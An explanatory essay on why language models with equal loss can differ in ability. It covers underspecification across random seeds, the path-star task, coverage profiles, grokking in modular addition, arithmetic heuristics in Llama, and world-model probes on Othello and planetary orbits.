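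## Do two models with the same loss have the same abilities?

A guarantee about population risk covers only a model's average loss on fresh examples. According to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), developers of language models use the loss to choose between models, decide when to stop training and allocate resources, on the assumption that a lower loss means better results on the tasks people care about. If that were strictly true, two models with the same loss would be equally good at those tasks.

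### What an average hides

Suppose a skill matters on one token in 10,000, such as the token that gives the result of a long calculation. A model without the skill gives the right token a probability of 0.7%, which is a loss of 5 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). A model with the skill gives the same token 61%, a loss of 0.5 nats. The skill lowers the loss on that token by 4.5 nats, but it lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.00045 nats.

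The skilled model could easily lose that much elsewhere. If it gave each of the other tokens a probability of 0.59973 where the unskilled model gave 0.60000, the two would have the same average loss. Nobody could then tell from the loss which model could do long calculations.

This kind of trade is impossible only at the lowest possible loss. Cross-entropy is the sum of the text's unpredictability and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the source's probabilities and the model's. The divergence is zero only if the model assigns the same probability as the source to every text the source produces. Two models at the minimum therefore make the same predictions on all such text, including the rare tokens.

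### Equal loss at the minimum

Models can differ even at the minimum loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models at or near it in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Nobody knows the minimum for real text, so they generated artificial text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a token from each) and OPT, an existing language model, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They could generate as much text as they needed, so memorising played no part. They trained their models to predict a blanked-out token instead of the next one, with the same cross-entropy loss.

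To measure what a model had learned, the team usually froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. With the grammar text, for example, the classifier predicted which of 50 grammatical categories a stretch of a sentence belonged to.

When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy on the new tasks kept rising, by 1.6 percentage points on one grammar task and 4.0 on a task with the hidden Markov text. Larger models also beat smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

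In the third comparison, they sabotaged a model with 235 million parameters. During training, they repeatedly fitted a classifier to its activations, then adjusted the model to make that classifier fail on other examples while keeping the prediction loss low. They also worked out how well a classifier would do if a model's activations were simply the correct probabilities, as in a giant lookup table.

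| Model, grammar text | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss but the worst results. On task B, the sabotaged model also did worse than a normally trained model with only 9 million parameters.

The sabotage experiment proves only that models with equal loss can differ in this way. The comparisons of training time and size are more informative about practice, because ordinary training produced the gap in those cases. But all three experiments concern how well people can adapt a model to a new task. Models this close to the minimum loss give nearly the same probabilities for the blanked-out tokens, and their differences appear only when someone trains a classifier on their activations.

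Liu and colleagues explain the differences by how flat the loss is around a model's weights. Even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, so each new batch keeps changing its weights after it has reached the minimum. Many weight settings share that minimum, and the team proved that, for basic gradient descent with very small steps, these changes gradually move the weights towards the flatter ones. This implicit bias selects among models with the same population risk, so it can't be closing a gap between training and test loss.

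Their measurements fit this account. The sabotaged model's loss curved more than twice as sharply around its weights as the standard model's (19.34 against 8.01), and its accuracy on a third grammar task was 5.5 points lower. As models grew, the curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. It is less clear why a flat solution should transfer better. Their only proof is for a toy language of matching brackets, where the flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets and sharper ones memorise sentences. They also had to rewrite each small network as an equivalent large one before comparing flatness across sizes, because flatness depends on how the weights represent a function.

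### Tests on real text

No model of real text comes near the minimum loss, so recent comparisons look for cases where a model with higher loss performs better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay in five groups of models. In the group based on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest held-out loss after pretraining, 2.6088 nats. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both models did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Even the smaller gap in loss, 0.012 nats, is 27 times the difference that the rare skill described above made to the loss. Three of the five groups contained such reversals.

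The shape of a network can matter too. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a network with 64 wide layers reached a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after both were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, but the deeper network was slightly better on downstream tasks.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Models can also agree on inputs from the training source but differ on others, like the two rules that fitted the points from 0 to 3. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. They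 then stress-tested all 50 networks on heavily corrupted copies of the test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
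| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A network's rank on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted images.

Although these networks were equally accurate, two of them typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%, compared with 25% on ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

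The random seed explains only the differences between the 50 networks. All of them did badly on ObjectNet, and choosing the best seed would have gained well under one percentage point. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where a better model exists with held-out accuracy just as high but nothing in the procedure selects it, from cases where the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, one published skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in its data, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault.

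The team found a similar pattern in ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy on one skin type varied more than sampling noise would suggest (p = 0.03), but the team describes that analysis as exploratory.

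### Teacher forcing and the path-star task

A model with low loss may still lack a particular ability because of how next-token training works. A common criticism is that small errors add up, so that with a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake about 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this criticism assumes the model has already learned to predict each token well, in which case a program that checked its output and backtracked could rescue the answer. They asked whether training always produces a good next-token predictor.

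In training, a language model predicts each token of an answer from all the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts each token from only the question and what it has already written.

That difference matters in the path-star task. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must give the one that ends at a stated goal. Suppose the central node is 7, the goal is 5, and the links, in random order, are 12→40, 7→31, 31→5 and 7→12. The answer is 7, 31, 5. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because the only link into 5 is from 31 and the only link into 31 is from 7.

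Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing leads the model away from this method:

1. To predict 5, the model already sees 7 and 31. It only has to find the link that starts with 31, and doesn't need to know the goal. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.
2. The cheat works for every node after the first step. Training finds it quickly, and those tokens then have almost nothing more to teach.
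3. Only the first step, from 7 to 31, still needs the goal. To get it right, the model must trace the whole path backwards internally before it writes anything.
4. A partly correct tracing procedure usually gives a wrong first step, so the loss offers no credit for getting closer. Under some assumptions, the search for the right procedure takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

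They trained two transformers and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 such graphs until the models fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, each model found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when there are five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This is good evidence that the models used the cheat.

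The average loss can make such a failure look small. A model that follows links perfectly but guesses evenly among five possible first steps has a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step and zero on the rest. That averages 0.40 nats over four nodes and 0.016 over 100, but in both cases the model picks the wrong path four times out of five.

Models learned the task much better when they were trained to write the path from goal to start, and even models trained from scratch could then solve it. Another method, "teacherless" training, replaced the visible part of the answer with a meaningless repeated token, so the model had to predict the entire path from the question alone. On most graphs this was too hard for the model to fit even the training data. With some easier graphs, it learned to solve new examples too, and in one experiment it learned the later nodes first, which is consistent with working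 backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that the method did not work consistently but still counts its successes as evidence against teacher forcing.

The task demands an immediate answer, with no room for working, so failing it doesn't show that language models can't plan. A model that first wrote the path backwards as notes would face the reversed task, which the networks learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects stories, where a writer has to settle the backstory before describing the conflict, but they say this would be hard to test.

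### What a minimum of the loss would guarantee

Training fails to find the correct path-star method, even though it has a lower loss than the cheat. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* examines what would follow if training did find the best network of each size.

Its theorem concerns tests that take a passage of real text and the next k tokens, then return 0 or 1. A test might return 1 whenever a line of arithmetic is wrong. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text.

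Suppose some test has advantage α. Multiplying the probability of each continuation it flags by e^−α, then rescaling, would lower the average loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token, where k is the window length in tokens. A slightly larger network could compute both the original predictions and this correction. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/(4k), no test of the permitted size and running time can have an advantage above ε. This argument doesn't require knowing the tests in advance. For ten-token windows and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

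The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model has rare skills, because the advantage is also an average. Mistakes on one token in 10,000 can give a ten-token test an advantage of at most about 0.001. Ruling out a test that weak would require detecting differences in loss of 0.000000025 nats.

The proof's assumptions are also demanding. It covers recurrent networks and requires training to reach the lowest loss available at each size, which it failed to do in the path-star experiments. Each window starts from real text, so the proof doesn't directly cover a model continuing from its own earlier mistakes. The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that bound is of the order of 10,240 raised to a multiple of 1,000. A real network might need far less time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

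The paper's example of prime factors suggests why the time bound might have to be so large. A writer can easily produce a sentence that gives a large number followed by its two prime factors, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. To continue the sentence after the large number, a model must factor it, which researchers believe is intractable when the primes are large and random. As with the path-star graphs, the text is easy to produce in one order and hard in the other.

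### The coverage principle

People often sample several answers from a language model and keep the best. For that purpose, and for the training stages that follow pretraining, it matters whether the model gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

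In this definition, x is a prompt, y is a whole answer drawn from the source of the training data, and p(y|x) and q(y|x) are the probabilities that the source and the model give that answer. The profile is the share of the source's answers for which p(y|x) is at least N times q(y|x). A smaller profile is better, despite the name.

An invented example shows how it can disagree with the loss. Let every prompt have one right answer, which the source always gives.

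| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 37% on every prompt | Nearly 100% on 95% of prompts, 1 in 22,000 on the rest |
| Loss per answer | 1 nat | 0.5 nats |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 5% |
| Success with one sample | 37% | 95% |
| Success with the best of 100 samples | Nearly 100% | About 95% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much better if people take its first answer, but model A overtakes it when each gets 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can check, also depends on the model sometimes sampling a correct answer. Model B would almost never do so on the hardest 5% of prompts, so it would get almost no reward to learn from there.

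A low loss does limit poor coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N ≤ D / log(N/e), where D is the KL divergence over whole answers. For model B with N = 100, the bound is 14%, and the true value is 5%. But D usually grows with the length of the answer. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound is then useless because it is above 100%.

Coverage can be good even when the loss is terrible. Suppose the source gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times, and the training set has 500 examples, so the answer has a 61% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and the model's expected loss on fresh examples is infinite. Yet the only answers it fails to cover make up 0.1% of the source's answers. This is possible because the loss depends on how much the model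 underestimates each answer's probability, while coverage only counts whether it underestimates by at least a factor of N.

The proof that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy uses this difference. When a model makes a training answer at least N times less likely than the true source does, that answer adds at least log N to the model's training loss relative to the source's. Minimising the loss therefore rules out a model that misses many training answers, because a better candidate would have a lower loss. The resulting guarantee can avoid the strong dependence on answer length that affects cross-entropy. It assumes that some setting of the model matches the source exactly and that training finds the best fit. For simplified linear models trained by basic gradient descent, the team proved that poor coverage on long answers can return, and that rescaling the gradients fixes it.

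In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. They compared both measures with pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary text, because that would require knowing the source's true probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore propose using a sort of tournament to choose between saved versions of a model. In this task, the tournament picked better versions than choosing by lowest KL divergence did.

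In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the pretraining loss so that some models concentrated probability on the actual next token and others spread it more widely. All reached a similar perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. After more training on text and then RLVR on mathematics, the concentrated models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters had higher average accuracy than the spread-out ones. They were also more likely to get at least one answer right in 64 attempts, although spreading probability might seem to keep more answers within reach. The concentrated models were already ahead of the standard ones before RLVR began. Because the perplexities were similar rather than identical, this is close to an equal-loss test on real text, but not quite one.

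### How well loss predicts benchmark scores

The researchers who found the reversals above accept that they are exceptions. Liu and colleagues describe pretraining loss as generally well correlated with results on other tasks, particularly as models grow. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, all five groups contained pairs where the model with the lower loss also did better after fine-tuning.

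Wu and colleagues' smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, fit the same pattern. With the standard loss, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, rose from 39.0% after 125 billion tokens to 48.3% after 500 billion. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 8.7% to 16.3%. At 500 billion tokens, the standard, concentrated and spread-out models were within 0.9 points of one another on HellaSwag and 0.5 points on TriviaQA. Models with similar perplexity had similar scores, at least at this size and before any reinforcement learning.

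The pattern holds across image networks with different designs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a much larger network trained on far more photographs. It scored 86.2% to ResNet-50's 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet, 52.0% to 25.9% on ObjectNet and 55.5% to 19.7% on pixelated images. These gaps are far larger than the typical differences between random seeds.

The size of the difference in loss explains much of the apparent conflict. A model that is better by half a nat per token must have improved on a great many tokens, and it has probably gained many useful skills in doing so. A difference of 0.01 nats can come from almost any tokens, so the effects of network shape, weight decay or chance on ability can easily outweigh it. Even a large difference may not predict ability if the pretraining data differ greatly from the task, a problem that *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models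 Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* raises for models trained on molecules.

Different families of language models may split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. If a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its loss on that word is 2.77 nats. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, it has predicted the word equally well, but its loss is 1.39 nats per token. Loss per character avoids this problem, provided both models are tested on the same text.

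## Do networks learn general rules or collections of heuristics?

Networks with equal loss can reach their answers in different ways. A network may apply one rule that covers every case, or many partial rules that together cover most cases. Researchers can sometimes tell which by analysing the trained network's internal computations, and they have done this most completely for a tiny transformer that learned to add.

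### Grokking and addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 is 113 + 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 51 comes after 50.

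The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues had already discovered this kind of delay and named it grokking (*Grokking*, 2022). Their most striking example was a network trained on division modulo 97, which fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on new ones.

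Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their network adds a and b:

1. It places each number n on a circle, at the angle 2πkn/113, and represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles with school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and the matching formula for the sine.
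3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It adds up these cosines for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer makes a + b − c equal to 113. The angle is then exactly k full turns, and its cosine is 1 whatever k is. The network weights its five frequencies slightly differently, but equal weights are enough to show the effect:

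| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 45 would almost tie with 37. The other frequencies break the tie.

The team tested its explanation with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation and measure the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components of the scores were making the predictions worse. The team also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. When they instead deleted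 the ten directions in the activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

This is among the strongest evidence we have about the inside of a network, and it shows that gradient descent can find a general rule that nobody put in the data. But the network was tiny, the task had a single tidy solution and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

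Related solutions appear across training runs. Other designs and training settings lead to different numbers of frequencies and different circuits, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits all carry out one abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometry in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

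### Why the training loss did not choose the rule

The network had memorised its 3,800 or so training sums long before it grokked. To track the change, Nanda and colleagues calculated the training loss without the five key frequencies, which shows how well the network can still do from memory, and the loss with only those frequencies, which shows how far the circle method has developed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the loss without the key frequencies rose, so the network was gradually shifting its training answers from memory to the circle method. The memorised part faded and the test loss suddenly dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after the rule was already in place.

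The training loss could not drive this shift, since it was nearly flat throughout. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay, which penalises large weights. The circle method gets the same answers with smaller weights than a memorised table needs, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

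Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by plotting training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. As the weights grow, the training loss falls steeply and then stays flat, in an L shape, while the test loss follows a U shape and is low only at middling sizes. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data but have no slope in the training loss to move it towards the smaller weights where test loss is low. They used this explanation to produce grokking with images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it in tasks like modular addition.

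But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues trained the network in their division example without it, and the network still generalised, though very late. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed to generalise, compared with most alternatives. It seems to strengthen a tendency towards general solutions that training can have without it.

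Delayed generalisation, or grokking, doesn't always mean that a network has discovered an algorithm. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, where there is no algorithm to discover. In modular addition, ablations establish that the network learned a rule, while the delay only led researchers to look for one.

### How language models do sums

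Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a rule like this in four general-purpose language models and found something much messier. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", without letting them write out any working. Their main results are for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token.

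They located the relevant parts with activation patching. First they ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its recorded value, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from 158 towards 38. The components that mattered form a "circuit", in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and the later layers work out the answer there. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance on problems it normally got right.

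About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for this. The team plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many showed a pattern that a person can describe. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. The team counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the problems it responded to and the problems that fit the pattern overlapped by more than 60%, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern.

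An invented example shows how such rules could combine to produce the answer to a subtraction problem, even though none of them performs subtraction. One rule supports answers from 150 to 180, and another supports numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third supports answers from 140 to 165, so only 158 has support from all three.

To test whether the patterns matter, the team switched off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that the pattern should cover, and by less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other patterns still supported them. Switching off the neurons for several of the patterns that fit a given problem did much more damage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

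The 96% figure means that the researchers found the parts of the model that do arithmetic, not that the patterns they named explain 96% of the arithmetic. They had to define those patterns themselves, and they admit that this imposes human categories on the network. Models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

The model's mistakes look like those of a collection of heuristics. On problems it got wrong, more heuristic neurons matched, on average, than on problems it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Some neurons also had gaps, such as one for even numbers that failed to respond to some of them. In saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no grokking-like switch to a better method.

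Still, the difference from modular addition is smaller than the labels imply. Each cosine in the circle method is also a partial rule. The one with frequency 14 gives nearly the same value for 37 and 45, and only the total of all five cosines identifies the right answer. The circle method is an algorithm because its five terms follow the same formula for all 12,769 sums and their total always peaks at the right answer, whereas Llama's rules have exceptions.

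Researchers may also miss regularities because they look for them in the wrong terms. Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in language models fine-tuned on addition, much like those in the tiny transformer. Nikankin and colleagues cite this earlier finding and accept it, but think it covers only part of a more complicated mechanism.

A general rule can look like a jumble if researchers analyse it the wrong way, as happened with multiplication modulo a prime. Networks grok this task, but earlier analyses found a confusing mixture of all possible frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the confusion came from how the numbers were ordered. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: for example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, you can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵, or 5. If researchers sort the numbers by exponent instead of by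 size, the network's features become tidy and show that it is again adding on a circle. Power and colleagues had pointed out four years earlier that modular multiplication and modular addition are the same apart from the names of the symbols. Nobody has shown that Llama's heuristics hide a similar order, but researchers who list patterns neuron by neuron could easily miss it.

### Othello and the definition of a world model

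A network that predicts the moves of a game or the path of a planet might also learn how the game or the planets work. It would then have what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea testable. It defines a world model as a set of states Φ and a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. A task fits the world model if its answers depend only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

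Suppose somebody walks along a line of five squares, starting at square 1, and the input lists the steps. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at square 2, so they lead to the same state. A learner with the right world model should treat the two lists alike in any task that depends only on the walker's position.

The best-known tests use Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It nearly always predicted legal moves, and a small classifier, called a probe, could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the predicted moves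 changed to match the edited board. This is better evidence than the probe alone that the transformer uses the board state to predict moves, since a network can contain information that it never uses.

A later analysis by Karvonen, Rager and others, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that an Othello network relies on many local heuristics. This need not count against a world model, because local rules can be enough in Othello. One typical rule is that a player may move to an empty square if the next square along a line holds an opposing disc and the one after that holds the player's own. There are 960 patterns of this kind across all the lines on the board, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of them applies. These rules are therefore enough to identify every legal move once the state of the board is known, whereas no finite list of such patterns covers all of arithmetic.

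Vafa and colleagues think probes are the wrong tool. Many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and the results depend on choices such as whether researchers label the discs "black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs". Their alternative, the inductive bias probe, examines what a network learns next:

1. Invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1.
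2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of that task, then record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat with 100 different random tasks.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same predictions, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different ones.

On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The scores fell short of 1 partly because the model tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. This is what one would expect from its training, because the loss at each step depends only on the next move.

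The scores are hard to interpret, however. A copy of the transformer that had not been pretrained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures pretraining did not help. Yet when the researchers trained both copies to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%, so pretraining must have taught the network something useful about the board. The Othello probe was also narrow. It used 210 ten-move openings, all rearrangements of the same moves.

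### Kepler without Newton

The most widely discussed experiment by Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. The law applies to much more than orbits.

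The team simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems it had never seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the planet's last position.

Then they applied the inductive bias probe, using tasks that depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor when it was given the true force at 1% of the points.

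A larger test used 10,000 solar systems. The researchers fed the predicted forces to symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. A simple method that had the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks instead of one law.

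The network is tiny compared with current language models, so a critic could attribute the result to its size. Too little training is a less likely explanation, because the network went through 20 billion tokens 25 times. A result from one small transformer trained only on coordinates is also weak evidence about large models trained on text, code and many other kinds of data.

The training data are a bigger problem. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws fit such data as well as Newton's do, so no loss on these positions could favour Newton's. Each planet also had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the planets' masses hardly affected their orbits, although the force depends on them directly. Unlike the transformer, the successful comparison method was given the masses.

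The team partly anticipated this. They gave the transformer two true forces for each test orbit, from which the effect of the masses can in principle be inferred. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motion. The regression still produced an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure.

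The nonsensical formulas don't show that the network was calculating the cosine of a cosine. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so a strange one may only mean that the predictions were bad.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Such models can output Newton's law when prompted, so they failed because they did not identify where it applied, not because they lacked it.

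### Is deep learning a search for short programs?

Grokking has led some researchers to suspect that deep learning in general works because it indirectly searches for short programs that explain the data. Searching for a program that fits a set of examples is called program synthesis. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a theoretically ideal way to do this, which is to consider every program at once, with a starting weight that halves for each extra bit of length, and discard those that contradict the data. A learner like this would eventually find any pattern that a computer can produce, but nobody can build one, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits and no general method can tell which programs will ever finish running.

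According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs with a practical amount of computation. A "program" here is a solution built from simple steps, each of which uses only a few inputs. The circle method is one example. Another is the way the image network InceptionV1 recognises a car. Olah and colleagues found that it combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. The network also uses many of these simpler detectors to recognise other objects.

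The hypothesis would explain why separately trained networks often develop similar internal features. It also fits the contrast between true and random labels, and the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks.

Supporters of the idea that networks learn short programs admit that two essential pieces are missing. The first is a definition of which program a set of weights contains. Without it, nobody can say how long the program is. The definition is hard to give because programs are discrete and weights are continuous. One could gradually change the weights of a network that runs program A into those of a network that runs program B, with no clear point at which the program changed. The second missing piece is an explanation of how gradient descent, which responds only to the local slope of the loss, could find short programs among so many possible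 programs.

Most networks also look nothing like tidy programs when researchers examine their internals. Supporters of the hypothesis reply by citing a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal how a microprocessor running Atari games worked, although it was certainly running programs. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If readable networks count as evidence for it and unreadable ones don't count against it, examining networks can only support it.

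The more traditional view is that deep learning is function approximation. Training adjusts a very flexible function until it closely fits the data. The network usually gets new cases right because they lie between training examples, where the function is smooth. This view explains generalisation without assuming that networks learn hidden programs, and it predicts that they will do poorly on inputs far from the training data, such as problems longer than any in training.

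The view that networks interpolate between training examples doesn't easily explain modular addition. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so an unseen sum doesn't lie between the training sums in any useful way until the network has learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. Calling the result an approximated function is true, but it leaves out this representation, which is the interesting part.

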